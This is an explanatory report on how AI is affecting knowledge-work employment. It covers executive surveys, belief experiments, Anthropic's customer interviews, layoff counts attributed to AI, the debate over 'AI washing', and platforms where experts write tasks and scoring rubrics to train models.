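The executives who expected the largest cuts worked at large firms and in hotels, restaurants, wholesale and retail. An employer's industry is a poor guide to its employees' occupations. A hotel chain, for example, also employs bookkeepers and people who answer booking queries, so these expectations could still fit the view that AI mainly threatens desk work.

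Like other employer surveys, this one can miss jobs lost because of what other firms do, and it can't include companies that don't exist yet. The forecasts are also about a year old. METR's time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, so an executive who judged AI by what it could do in late 2025 might give a different answer now.

### How 734 executives became half a million jobs

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 American financial executives in late 2025. Most of the answers came through a regular survey run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. Executives estimated how much AI had changed their firm's total employment in 2025 and would change it in 2026. They chose from seven ranges, including "little to no change", and the researchers replaced each range with a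 single number, usually its midpoint, so a decrease of 1 to 5% counted as 3%.

Firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their employment by an average of 0.7% in 2026, while smaller firms expected an increase of 0.08%. Firms chose from ranges that are wide compared with these averages. For example, the average for large firms would be −0.7% if 23% of them chose a decrease of 1 to 5%, counted as 3%, and the rest chose no change. The true average would be about −0.2% if all the firms in that 23% cut 1% of their jobs, and about −1.2% if they all cut 5%.

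To convert percentage changes into numbers of jobs, Baslandze and colleagues first weighted the answers to match the mix of industries and firm sizes in the US economy, giving more weight to firms with more employees. They then multiplied the average change in each of four sectors by the number of people who work in that sector.

| Sector | Expected change in jobs in 2026 because of AI | 95% confidence interval |
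|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing and construction | −57,665 | −124,403 to +9,072 |
| Low-skill services | −61,638 | −209,484 to +86,208 |
| High-skill services | −271,290 | −443,692 to −98,888 |
| Finance | −111,243 | −148,024 to −74,462 |
| Total | −501,836 | −741,394 to −262,279 |

Press reports rounded the total to 502,000 jobs, which is less than 0.4% of US employment. The figure is a forecast of net job losses, after subtracting any growth that firms expected from AI, and not a count of layoffs. Its confidence interval accounts for chance variation in which firms responded, but not for the possibility that executives predict badly. Still, about three-quarters of the expected losses are in finance and high-skill services, which employ many knowledge workers.

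The executives predicted that the share of employees doing routine clerical work would fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, mostly at large firms. They expected the share of engineers, data analysts and other skilled technical staff to rise by a smaller amount, mostly at small firms. A clerk whose job disappears at a large bank may therefore have to change both employer and occupation to benefit from that rise. The survey gave accounting as an example of routine clerical work, so some of the clerical workers affected may have years of training.

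When asked which roles AI would replace, half of the executives said none, 44% described some replacement and 6% were unsure. They named office and administrative jobs most often, while they often described professional and technical work as something AI would improve. The firms that reported the largest productivity gains tended to use AI to develop products or reach customers. Cutting labour costs was not reliably linked to productivity gains, though it mattered somewhat more at large firms.

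Most firms were also spending too little to replace many people. The median large firm planned to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median smaller firm $357, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. Executives believed AI had raised productivity by more than their firms' revenue and staff numbers implied. Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue may take time to arrive. The executives could also be overestimating the gains, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

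### Why consultancies find so many layoffs

Nearly all executives polled by Mercer, a workforce consultancy, expect AI to lead to layoffs. Part of the gap between this result and the central-bank surveys comes from differences in what respondents are asked. Suppose 100 companies have 1,000 employees each, and 95 of them expect to dismiss five people each because of AI. A pollster who asks whether they expect any AI layoffs will find that 95% do. An economist who asks the same companies for the percentage change in employment will find an average fall of just under 0.5%, or no change if each of the 95 also plans to hire five engineers to work with AI.

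Wording can't explain the whole gap, because only 44% of the executives Baslandze and colleagues surveyed could name any work that AI would replace. Sampling probably explains much of the rest. Consultancies tend to poll large companies, their main customers, although most employers are small. Both central-bank surveys found that large companies expect bigger cuts. Baslandze and colleagues corrected their estimate of job losses for the overrepresentation of large companies, but a consultancy's headline percentage is often just a share of respondents, with no such correction.

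Mercer also pays for the poll and can gain business from it, since an executive who reads that nearly every competitor is about to reorganise its staff around AI has a reason to hire Mercer to help. This doesn't make the result false, but it affects which questions a consultancy asks and which answer it puts in the press release. A poll like Mercer's may fairly measure how many large companies expect to cut at least some jobs, but it can't show how many jobs they will cut.

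### Telling tax advisers what a computer can do

None of these surveys can show whether believing that AI can do the work leads employers to plan for fewer staff. A firm in financial trouble might plan job cuts and take a keen interest in AI. Researchers can test this by changing the beliefs of a randomly chosen group of employers and comparing their plans with those of the other employers.

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, ran such an experiment on German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. They emailed everyone on the official register, at more than 80,000 addresses, and analysed 1,736 responses. Most came from small practices, with a median of nine employees. The advisers first estimated what share of core tasks could be automated in four tax occupations.

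The researchers then divided them at random into four equal groups. One group saw only their own estimates again. The others saw their estimates next to those of the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, for clerks and assistants, for advisers and auditors, or for all four occupations. The institute calculates what share of an occupation's core tasks a computer could perform fully automatically with current technology. Nearly all the advisers had guessed too low:

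| Occupation | Institute's estimate | Advisers who guessed lower | Average rise in belief after seeing all four estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

The advisers were most willing to change their minds about clerks and assistants, and least willing to do so about tax advisers, the occupation of 98% of them. Brüll and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have stronger convictions about more complex jobs, though people may also be reluctant to believe that a computer could do their own work.

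Advisers who had seen the institute's estimates did not change their hiring or dismissal plans. Brüll and colleagues matched the respondents to records from Germany's largest aggregator of job advertisements and found no change in the vacancies they posted. But the advisers who had seen the estimates expected higher revenue and profits, mainly because they expected their less qualified staff to bring in more revenue per hour. They planned more training and were more open to buying AI tools. They expected almost no extra growth in wages, so the owners would keep most of the gain.

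The unusual German market for tax advice probably made job cuts less attractive. A national schedule largely fixes the fees, so a practice that becomes more efficient can't win clients by undercutting its rivals, but it also doesn't have to pass the saving on. It earns more by serving more clients with the same staff. Practices have struggled for years to find clerks, so many may have had more work than they could take on. An accounting firm with falling demand might react to the same information by cutting jobs.

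This null result doesn't prove that automation won't eliminate jobs in the profession. A small practice may not save enough hours to cut a whole post. The institute's estimates also describe what computers could do in principle, and ordinary accounting software could already support most of a clerk's tasks before generative AI. An adviser who learned that a clerk's job was 100% automatable also knew that the practice still needed its clerks. Practices that already used AI regularly did change their plans, planning both fewer dismissals and less hiring.

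### Managers who saw a warning

The tax advisers mostly owned their practices, so they stood to profit from automation. In a larger company, the person who decides whether a team uses AI is often a manager who won't share in the profits and might lose staff. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, tested how such managers respond to news about AI.

On 24 and 25 November 2025, a survey experiment recruited 1,995 people with supervisory responsibilities from an online panel, half in the US and half in the UK. At the start, only 13% expected AI to displace labour, while more than half expected it to help workers. Each then watched one of three randomly assigned videos of about two minutes: 40% saw neutral facts about AI companies, 30% saw a summary of research on how AI raises productivity, and 30% saw evidence that AI may displace workers. Afterwards,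 the managers said how likely they were to expand or reduce their team's use of AI, whether they would argue for more of it, and how they expected staff numbers to change over the next year.

Managers who saw the displacement video wanted less AI and fewer staff than those who saw the neutral video. Their intention to adopt AI or argue for it was 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower, which means about two-thirds of them scored below the neutral group's average, compared with half if the video had made no difference. Their staffing plans were 0.2 standard deviations lower, which put 58% of them below the average. If managers thought of AI as a cheap substitute for staff, the displacement video should have made them want more AI, not less, along with fewer people.

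The productivity video had no clear effect overall, probably because most managers already thought AI was useful. It did make managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to argue for AI. Neither video changed how willing managers were to speak up for hiring or against layoffs.

About half of the managers' retreat from AI came from seeing fewer benefits in it, and half from seeing more risks. These beliefs do not explain why they also planned to employ fewer people. Merritt and colleagues think the managers were trying to preserve the status quo, which fits with the finding that those who had been planning to expand their teams turned against AI more strongly than others. Managers who had just heard that AI was reducing demand for workers may also have thought it safer to wait before hiring. If so, talk of displacement could reduce hiring before AI has taken over any work.

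This is weaker evidence than the German job advertisements because Merritt and colleagues measured intentions a few minutes after the video, and managers may have felt differently a week later. The effect on staffing was also clear only among American managers at first, though the difference between the countries disappeared after the researchers adjusted for managers' existing plans and use of AI. A lower score on the staffing scale could mean that a manager planned a smaller increase rather than cuts.

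### Interviews with Anthropic's customers

In a study published on 23 November 2026, Anthropic reported on 66 interviews it conducted at 58 American companies that use Claude. The companies included start-ups, century-old manufacturers, hedge funds, law firms and trucking companies (Faisal, 2026, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*). About two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Only two described someone losing a job because AI had made the position unnecessary. Ten had hired more people because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools (Neely, 2026, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*).

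The Chinese business site Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026) reports that where interviewees described a clear benefit from their companies' use of AI, it was more or better output in 55% of cases and lower costs in 19%. This agrees with what finance chiefs told Baslandze and colleagues. Companies could still hire less, because they have less need to recruit if their current staff get more work done.

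Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for American business as a whole. The sample leaves out companies that never bought Claude, and an interviewee who persuaded their employer to pay for it has a reason to exaggerate what it achieved. Anthropic sells AI to businesses and worries about public opinion, so its ideal result would be that its product greatly increases output and hardly anyone gets fired, which is close to what it found. The finding of reduced hiring is less flattering to Anthropic and therefore somewhat more believable. The interviews were anonymous, which gave companies less reason to hide layoffs, but nobody checked their answers against payrolls.

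Interviews with a seller's own customers are much better evidence of how replacement happens than of how often it happens. One of Anthropic's customers stopped recruiting analysts because its executives had learned to query the database themselves, a reason that a survey with seven answer ranges can't capture.

### From slower growth to dismissal

The companies described several ways of needing fewer people, and simple arithmetic shows why dismissal tends to come last. Suppose a company has 100 people who review documents. Ten leave every year, and the number of documents is about to grow by 8%. Without AI, the company needs 108 reviewers next year, so it has to hire 18. If AI increases the number of documents each person can review, the company needs 108 divided by (1 + the gain):

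| Gain in output per reviewer | Reviewers needed | New hires | Reviewers to move or dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 108 | 18 | 0 |
| 8% | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 35% | 80 | 0 | 10 |

With a gain of 8%, the company grows without adding staff. With a gain of 20%, it also doesn't replace people who leave, so it stops recruiting even though nobody has lost a job. Only a larger gain leaves it with more staff than it needs. A company whose workload grows faster, or whose staff leave more often, can absorb a larger gain without dismissing anyone.

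The table also helps explain how nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment while two-thirds of Anthropic's customers were hiring less. With a gain of 8%, the company has 100 reviewers before and after. An executive could truthfully tell a central bank that employment had not changed, because headcount was the same as last year, and tell Anthropic that the company had nearly halved its hiring, because it would otherwise have had more staff. Anthropic's customers also probably use AI more intensively than the average firm, and Anthropic published their answers about ten months after Yotzov and colleagues finished their survey.

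Regional Federal Reserve banks are starting to ask firms directly about hiring. In autumn 2025, the Cleveland Fed's survey of businesses in Ohio and parts of three neighbouring states included a set of questions on employment and hiring (Isler and Huettner 2025, *SORCE Insights*). The bank repeated them between 29 October and 5 November 2026 and added one that asked firms to describe AI's impact on employment and hiring (Isler 2026, *SORCE Insights*). Answers to this question can reveal jobs that a company decided not to create, but only if the respondent remembers the earlier plan.

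**Growing without adding staff** was the most common way Anthropic's customers cut recruitment. An engineering manager at a health company told the interviewers that extra capacity from AI meant it did not need to hire as many people. Six start-ups estimated that without AI they would need, on average, four times their current staff. Some of them couldn't have afforded that many people and might not exist without AI, so the difference shouldn't be counted as lost jobs. Citing the Wall Street Journal, GlobeSt (2026) reported that many large companies also intended to keep their headcount flat or reduce it in 2026 while relying more on technology. It named Shopify and the financial company Chime among those planning no growth in staff. ServiceNow's finance chief told investors in October 2026 that greater efficiency meant "we're able to not hire as many people", according to Neely. ServiceNow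 also sells AI to businesses, so this is partly an advertisement.

Some of the hiring that employers have dropped from their plans may still happen. One of Anthropic's customers introduced an AI tool that checks documents against its approval rules, and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Huxiu adds that the plan depended on existing reviewers doing twice as much work. Some finished a document in two minutes, but others still took more than ten, and managers who had trouble persuading them to do more were considering offering gift cards. If the slower reviewers don't speed up, the company will have to hire more people or let documents pile up.

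Employees can also keep the saved time for themselves, and then it doesn't reduce the number of jobs until their employer finds out. An executive at another company found that staff weren't admitting how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs.

**Leaving posts empty** when people resign accounted for about a third of the reductions in hiring. Employers can do this without announcing it or telling anyone that AI is doing their job. In the November 2025 Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's regular summary of what businesses tell its regional banks, more districts reported firms limiting staff numbers through hiring freezes and attrition than through layoffs. A few firms said that AI had replaced entry-level positions or let them hire less. These reports are anecdotal, but payroll records also show that employment of young workers in occupations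 exposed to AI has weakened mainly through reduced hiring.

Beginners lose most when employers leave posts empty, because they would have filled many of them. The company whose executives now query the database themselves decided it could do without junior analysts. Neely objects that juniors learn what to question by writing those queries and defending the results. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly look for autonomy and judgement and put less emphasis on technical expertise. People with little experience have had few chances to demonstrate autonomy or judgement.

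Employers prefer to talk about **moving people to other work**, and some of their examples are convincing. At a construction company, project managers used to phone every site each morning and write a daily report for clients. An AI agent now does this, and the managers spend the time talking to clients about more important problems. At a law firm where AI now writes the first drafts, juniors review them with senior lawyers so that they still learn to tell a good draft from a bad one. Other companies have merged several jobs, such as product manager, designer, programmer and tester, into one. The merged job may be more interesting, but the company will need fewer people unless it builds a lot more products.

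**Dismissals** were rare among Anthropic's customers, at least for their own employees in the US. Besides the two companies that eliminated positions, five companies dismissed staff who firmly refused to use AI. Whether AI displaced those people depends on whether the companies replaced them, since hiring more willing workers would leave the number of jobs unchanged.

Contractors had much less protection. Nine of the companies cut outside contracts for software development, customer service, legal work or similar services, and many of the contractors were abroad. One financial company cut more than 100 overseas data and software contractors. An executive at another company said it had dropped its overseas design firm because AI was faster, better and cheaper. Sequoia Capital advised AI start-ups to take over this kind of contract work first. Executives can leave out these cuts when they report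 no change in employment.

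## Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Companies that dismiss hundreds of people usually give a reason, and more of them now name AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm, keeps the most widely quoted record of these reasons. Employers pay it to help the people they dismiss find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced, and since 2023 it has listed AI as a separate reason.

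### How the count works

Challenger, Gray & Christmas sorts announced layoffs into categories using state labour departments' data on mass layoffs, according to the financial exchange operator CME Group (2026). It counts each job under only one reason. In its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), the figures in 28 categories add up exactly to the year's total of 1,206,374 cuts. If a company blames both AI and weak sales, Challenger has to choose one category or divide the jobs between the two.

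That choice can change the total substantially. For 2025, Challenger listed 54,836 job cuts under AI and another 20,219 under "technological update (possibly AI)". Counting both categories would raise the AI total by 37%. AI may also have contributed to some of the 133,611 cuts that employers attributed to restructuring, and employers gave no reason for another 21,918.

Announced cuts can exceed the number of jobs people lose. CME Group warns that some cuts only remove vacancies or planned posts, and that some never happen. Long-term plans also distort the monthly figures. In November 2026, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble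 has its headquarters, announced 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger seems to have counted several years of planned reductions in a single month.

The count also leaves out people whom companies never hired, posts they quietly left empty, freelancers who lost their clients, and foreign employers' cuts abroad. Fortune (2024) quoted a prediction that within three years companies would "have replaced you without making a big announcement". According to the blog post *The AI Layoff Taxonomy*, Meta cancelled about 6,000 open roles, which put no current employee out of work.

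Challenger's count misses even most ordinary layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that US employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in a typical month. At that rate, the cuts that Challenger recorded in the first 11 months of 2026 were about 4% of the total. Scaling up the AI figure to match would be wrong, because companies large enough to announce layoffs are also more likely to use AI.

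### From 55,000 cuts to 142,000

Employers blamed AI for 54,694 job cuts from January to November 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). In the same months of 2026 they blamed it for 142,393, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), citing Challenger's November report. Human Resources Director also quotes a running total of 214,218 AI cuts since 2023, which equals the 2026 figure plus the 71,825 that Challenger had counted from 2023 to the end of 2025.

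AI's share of all announced cuts rose from under 5% to about 21%, partly because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons. The total for the 11 months was 692,510, down 41% from a year earlier. About three-fifths of the fall came from government, which had made large cuts in early 2025. Excluding government, the total still fell by more than a fifth.

Most of the AI cuts came before August. Employers had blamed AI for 112,713 job cuts by the end of July, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) shows that AI was the most common reason for job cuts in each month from March to June. The April figure below comes from Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site. The figures for the first quarter, July and August–September are differences between running totals.

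| Period in 2026 | Announced cuts attributed to AI |
|---|---|
| January–March | 27,645 |
| April | 21,490 |
| May | 38,579 |
| June | 14,029 |
| July | 10,970 |
| August–September | 7,423 |
| October | 1,265 |
| November | 20,992 |

A few large employers can cause a jump like the 16-fold rise in layoffs attributed to AI between October and November, which doesn't reflect an equal improvement in AI's ability to replace people. Procter & Gamble's plan alone would account for most of the rise if Challenger listed those cuts under AI. The yearly totals are more informative than the monthly ones, but they also depend on a few large announcements.

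The numbers are small relative to the whole economy. US employers have about 160 million people on their payrolls, so 142,393 cuts are about 0.09% of jobs. At the usual rate of layoffs, that many Americans lose their jobs every two and a half days. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

Challenger doesn't publish the occupations of the people who lose their jobs, so its count doesn't show how many were knowledge workers, but its industry figures give some indication. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts for all reasons from January to November 2026, more than any other industry, and many of their employees are programmers or other highly trained staff. Legal employers announced only 497 cuts for any reason in all of 2025.

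### Blaming AI for different things

Companies that attribute layoffs to AI do not always mean that software now does the work. The homework-help company Chegg cut staff after losing customers to AI products, and Dropbox laid people off to make room for recruits with AI skills, as Fortune reported. Snape (2026), in *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?*, describes insurers that put the savings from job cuts into technology without clear evidence that it is producing results. The chief executive of the software company IgniteTech replaced nearly 80% of the workforce after staff resisted AI, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*.

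These cases have different implications for skilled workers. Chegg's staff lost work to AI, though Chegg didn't automate that work itself. At Dropbox and IgniteTech, other people filled at least some of the jobs. An insurer that cuts jobs to pay for software may still need the work done, and will find out only later whether the software can do it.

### Block's 4,000 jobs

Block is probably the largest clear case of a company blaming AI for cuts to expert jobs. In February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced in a public letter that the payments company would shrink from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He wrote that the business was strong, and that AI tools combined with smaller, flatter teams had changed what it takes to run a company. Block employed many software engineers, who already used Goose, an AI agent the company had built.

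But Dorsey didn't identify in his letter what work AI had taken over from the 4,000 people. Overhiring could also explain the cuts. Block grew from fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to more than 12,000 three years later, and Dorsey admitted that it had hired too many during the pandemic. Even after the cuts, it was about one and a half times its pre-pandemic size. Dorsey may well have been right that 6,000 people with AI could run Block, but perhaps 7,000 could have run it without AI.

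Investors welcomed the cuts, and Dorsey predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. Nine months later, there was little sign of such changes outside the technology sector, and employers overall were announcing fewer cuts than in 2025.

### Support staff and chatbots

The evidence of what AI did is better in customer service. In September 2025, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling so many customer conversations. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026) lists this as 4,000 jobs lost. However, Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of support staff to other work, such as sales, and had stopped filling vacant support posts. The number of support jobs therefore fell by about 4,000, but fewer people were dismissed.

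Salesforce's support engineers did fairly skilled work, solving technical problems in complicated business software. Benioff had a reason to exaggerate, because the AI agents were Salesforce's own product, Agentforce. But he described specifically what the agents did, which Dorsey had not.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, froze hiring in December 2023 because of tools like ChatGPT. "We need fewer people to do the same thing," it said, according to Fortune. Two months later, Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Most of these agents worked for outside contractors, so Klarna could cut them without dismissing its own employees. Its own workforce also shrank, from about 5,500 to 3,400 in two years, mainly because it didn't replace people who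 left.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that service quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. This was only a partial reversal, although Founder Reports calls it a reversal. Klarna kept its AI assistant, which it said by late 2025 was doing the work of 853 agents. The assistant had taken over most of the simple queries, but Klarna had wrongly assumed that it could also handle the difficult ones.

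In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, the bank apologised, admitted that it still needed the jobs and let the staff keep them. If the union had not challenged the bank's figures, the 45 jobs might have been counted as layoffs caused by AI.

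### Insurers join in

By late 2026, companies outside technology were also blaming AI for job cuts. US insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, more than in any month of the 2008 financial crisis, and *Human Resources Director* reports that Allstate named AI as a factor in its reductions. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, describes Allstate's cuts as part of an AI efficiency programme.

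Allstate's chief executive, Tom Wilson, told investors in November that an AI assistant called ALLIE now handles millions of service calls, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (2026). Hemenway (2026), in *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*, reports that the company plans to give customers an AI agent of their own. Allstate's announcements about ALLIE are mostly about calls, and answering routine calls requires much less training than judging a claim or pricing a risk. The company also had a reason to save money that was unrelated to AI. Insurance Journal, which published Hemenway's article, reported the same week that Allstate's quarterly net income had dropped 45% because of higher catastrophe losses.

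The chief executive of Allianz Partners, a European company that sells travel insurance and roadside assistance, confirmed that it will cut up to 1,800 jobs because of its growing use of AI, according to Reuters' *Allianz to cut up to 1,800 jobs due to increasing AI use* (2026). *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (Kahl, 2026) also links the cuts to the company's push to adopt AI. Earlier reports said that most of the jobs were in call centres.

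In these cases, the evidence that AI took over the work is strongest for call handling, where Klarna and Salesforce could count the conversations that AI handled. It is weakest for the most highly trained people, such as Block's engineers and product managers, because outsiders can't easily check how much of their work AI does.

### The charge of AI washing

Critics call it AI washing when a company blames AI for job cuts that have other causes. Companies have a motive to do this because blaming AI makes them look modern and efficient, while admitting that they hired too many people suggests bad management, and admitting that sales are falling frightens investors. Companies that sell AI, such as Salesforce, also promote their products when they attribute layoffs to it.

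Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that companies blame AI for layoffs because they think investors want to hear it. He advises people to read past the headline, because companies often announce only that they expect AI to cover the work. He said that a few decades ago, share prices stopped rising after layoff announcements because investors noticed that companies weren't carrying out all the cuts.

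Amazon's executives gave different explanations for its October 2025 layoffs. The company cut 14,000 jobs that month and another 16,000 in January, mostly office jobs. In the October memo to staff, senior vice-president Beth Galetti called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and said that Amazon needed "to be organized more leanly", according to the trade publication Human Resources Director. Days later, chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, but by the company's culture, and he wanted fewer layers of management. Many readers of Galetti's memo took it to mean that AI was doing the work of the 14,000, though she did not explicitly say so.

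Trackers can also count forecasts as layoffs. Founder Reports lists 7,800 jobs for IBM. In 2023, IBM's chief executive said AI could replace that many back-office posts over five years, and IBM paused hiring for such work. *The AI Layoff Taxonomy* points out that IBM's total headcount later rose.

A survey suggests that companies often cut jobs before AI can do the work. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan reported in Harvard Business Review in January 2026 that 21% of about 1,000 executives worldwide said their organisations had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI. Only 2% reported large cuts because of AI already in use. These shares are hard to reconcile with the central-bank surveys, so the sample probably leaned towards large companies keen on AI. The gap between 21% and 2% is still striking because both figures come from the same group of executives.

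Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) argues that if AI were replacing labour on a large scale, productivity growth should be accelerating, but it generally isn't. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, told *Human Resources Director* in October that there is no sign in the labour data of AI replacing workers in large numbers.

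Both are good arguments against the idea that AI has already replaced millions of people, but they don't show whether AI caused the cuts that companies attribute to it. If AI did all the work of the 142,393 people in Challenger's 2026 count and the economy produced as much as before, output per worker would rise by about 0.09%, far too little to notice in national statistics. The Oxford Economics analysis also dates from January, when employers still named AI much less often than other reasons for job cuts.

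### Cutting first and automating later

One reply to the charge of AI washing is that it makes no difference to the person dismissed. If an employer cuts an analyst's job because it expects AI to do the analysis, the analyst loses the salary whether or not the employer turns out to be right. The employer's belief about AI still caused the loss, unless the employer would have cut the job anyway and used AI as an excuse.

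Whether the AI can do the work affects how long the job stays lost. If it can, the job is gone for good, which is displacement in the full sense. If it can't, the employer has to rehire, as Commonwealth Bank did within weeks, or overload the remaining staff, or leave the work undone. The last two options save the employer money, but AI has not taken over the work.

AI can also become able to do the work of people who were laid off too early. At the pace of progress that METR measured, a company that dismissed programmers prematurely in January 2026 could have had much more capable tools by December. It would then have little reason to rehire, even if its original announcement had been based mostly on hope. The best test of an AI layoff is therefore whether the company does the same amount of work with fewer people, including contractors, a year or two later. Companies rarely publish enough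 information to check this.

### Asking employers on an official form

Governments could ask employers the reason for layoffs. Federal law requires most companies with at least 100 employees to give notice of a mass layoff, but they don't have to say whether AI caused it. New York's own notice law also covers smaller employers. In March 2025, the state added a question to its notice form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" was a reason for the layoffs. Employers who tick the box then name the technology, such as AI or robots.

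Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices since then had ticked the box. They included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which had both talked publicly about AI making them more efficient. Employers may have been more careful on a government form than in a memo or an interview, which would support the charge of AI washing. Jassy's explanation for the October cuts, for example, is consistent with leaving the box empty. But companies may also have feared that being the first to tick it would bring bad publicity or new regulation. A manager who plans to spread the work among the remaining staff, all of whom use AI, could honestly answer either way. Connecticut has since passed a similar disclosure requirement.

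In the US Senate, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had decided not to fill. The count of unfilled posts would fill one of the largest gaps in the federal data. The data would still omit lost freelance and overseas contracts, and employers would still decide for themselves which cuts to attribute to AI. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

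## Platforms that hire out expert labour

A company can stop using a freelancer without announcing it or giving notice, so layoff counts miss this lost work. But the online platforms that connect freelancers with clients record each job, and some publish figures. On some platforms, professionals earn money by training AI to do their kind of work, while on others they sell ordinary work to clients who can now ask AI for it instead.

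### How experts train a model

AI developers can often check a model's code by running it, but they can't check the quality of a legal memo with a simple program, so they pay professionals to write tests. Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruit these professionals, and Mercor also publishes the APEX benchmarks. Mercor and Turing started out matching companies with programmers, often in other countries, and moved into AI training when AI developers began asking for experts.

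A hypothetical commercial lawyer might do the first three steps of the work in an afternoon:

1. The lawyer writes a realistic task, such as a supply contract with the question of what it would cost the client to end it a year early.
2. The lawyer writes a model answer, which the developer can use as an example to imitate or as a reference for grading.
3. The lawyer writes a scoring guide, or rubric, that divides a good answer into points: four for the right penalty, three for noticing the 60-day notice period, two for citing the right clause and one for clear advice.
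4. The AI model attempts the task several times, and usually a second model scores each attempt against the guide. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

In one common version of the last step, the training signal for each attempt is

signal = score of the attempt − average score of all attempts.

If four attempts earn 3, 5, 5 and 9 points, the average is 5.5. The best attempt gets a signal of +3.5, which makes the model more likely to answer that way, and the worst gets −2.5, which makes it less likely to. The developer can reuse the scoring guide thousands of times but pays the lawyer once. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, similarly writes in *Unlocking human potential in the AI economy* (2025) that experts teach an agent a task once, "so the agent can do it a million times".

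The formula also makes the work harder as models improve. If all four attempts earn full marks, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers want tasks that their models still fail. Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of these workers for a feature in The Verge, which Longreads excerpted. One was a linguist who used to produce three or four scoring guides a week. By late 2025, the model could answer almost anything the linguist asked, and one guide a week was a good result. The project soon ended, and five months later the linguist hadn't found another.

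Developers also want longer exercises. Dzieza describes teams of consultants or bankers who play the staff of an invented company and write a hundred or more documents for it. Other workers then use the documents to set tasks for a model. According to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor bought Deeptune in 2026, after Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in.

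### The former bankers at OpenAI

OpenAI has used experts in this way to teach its models the work of junior investment bankers. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload*, described a project code-named Mercury. More than 100 former bankers, from firms including JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, were earning $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models (spreadsheets that forecast how a deal would turn out) for deals such as restructurings and stock-market listings.

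Applicants first spent about 20 minutes with a chatbot that asked about their careers, then took a test on financial statements and another on modelling. Once hired, they had to submit one spreadsheet a week. It had to follow the industry's conventions down to margin sizes and italicised percentages, and a reviewer sent back corrections before it went into OpenAI's systems. At that rate, 100 people produce about 5,000 spreadsheets a year, and every bank that uses the resulting AI benefits from all of them.

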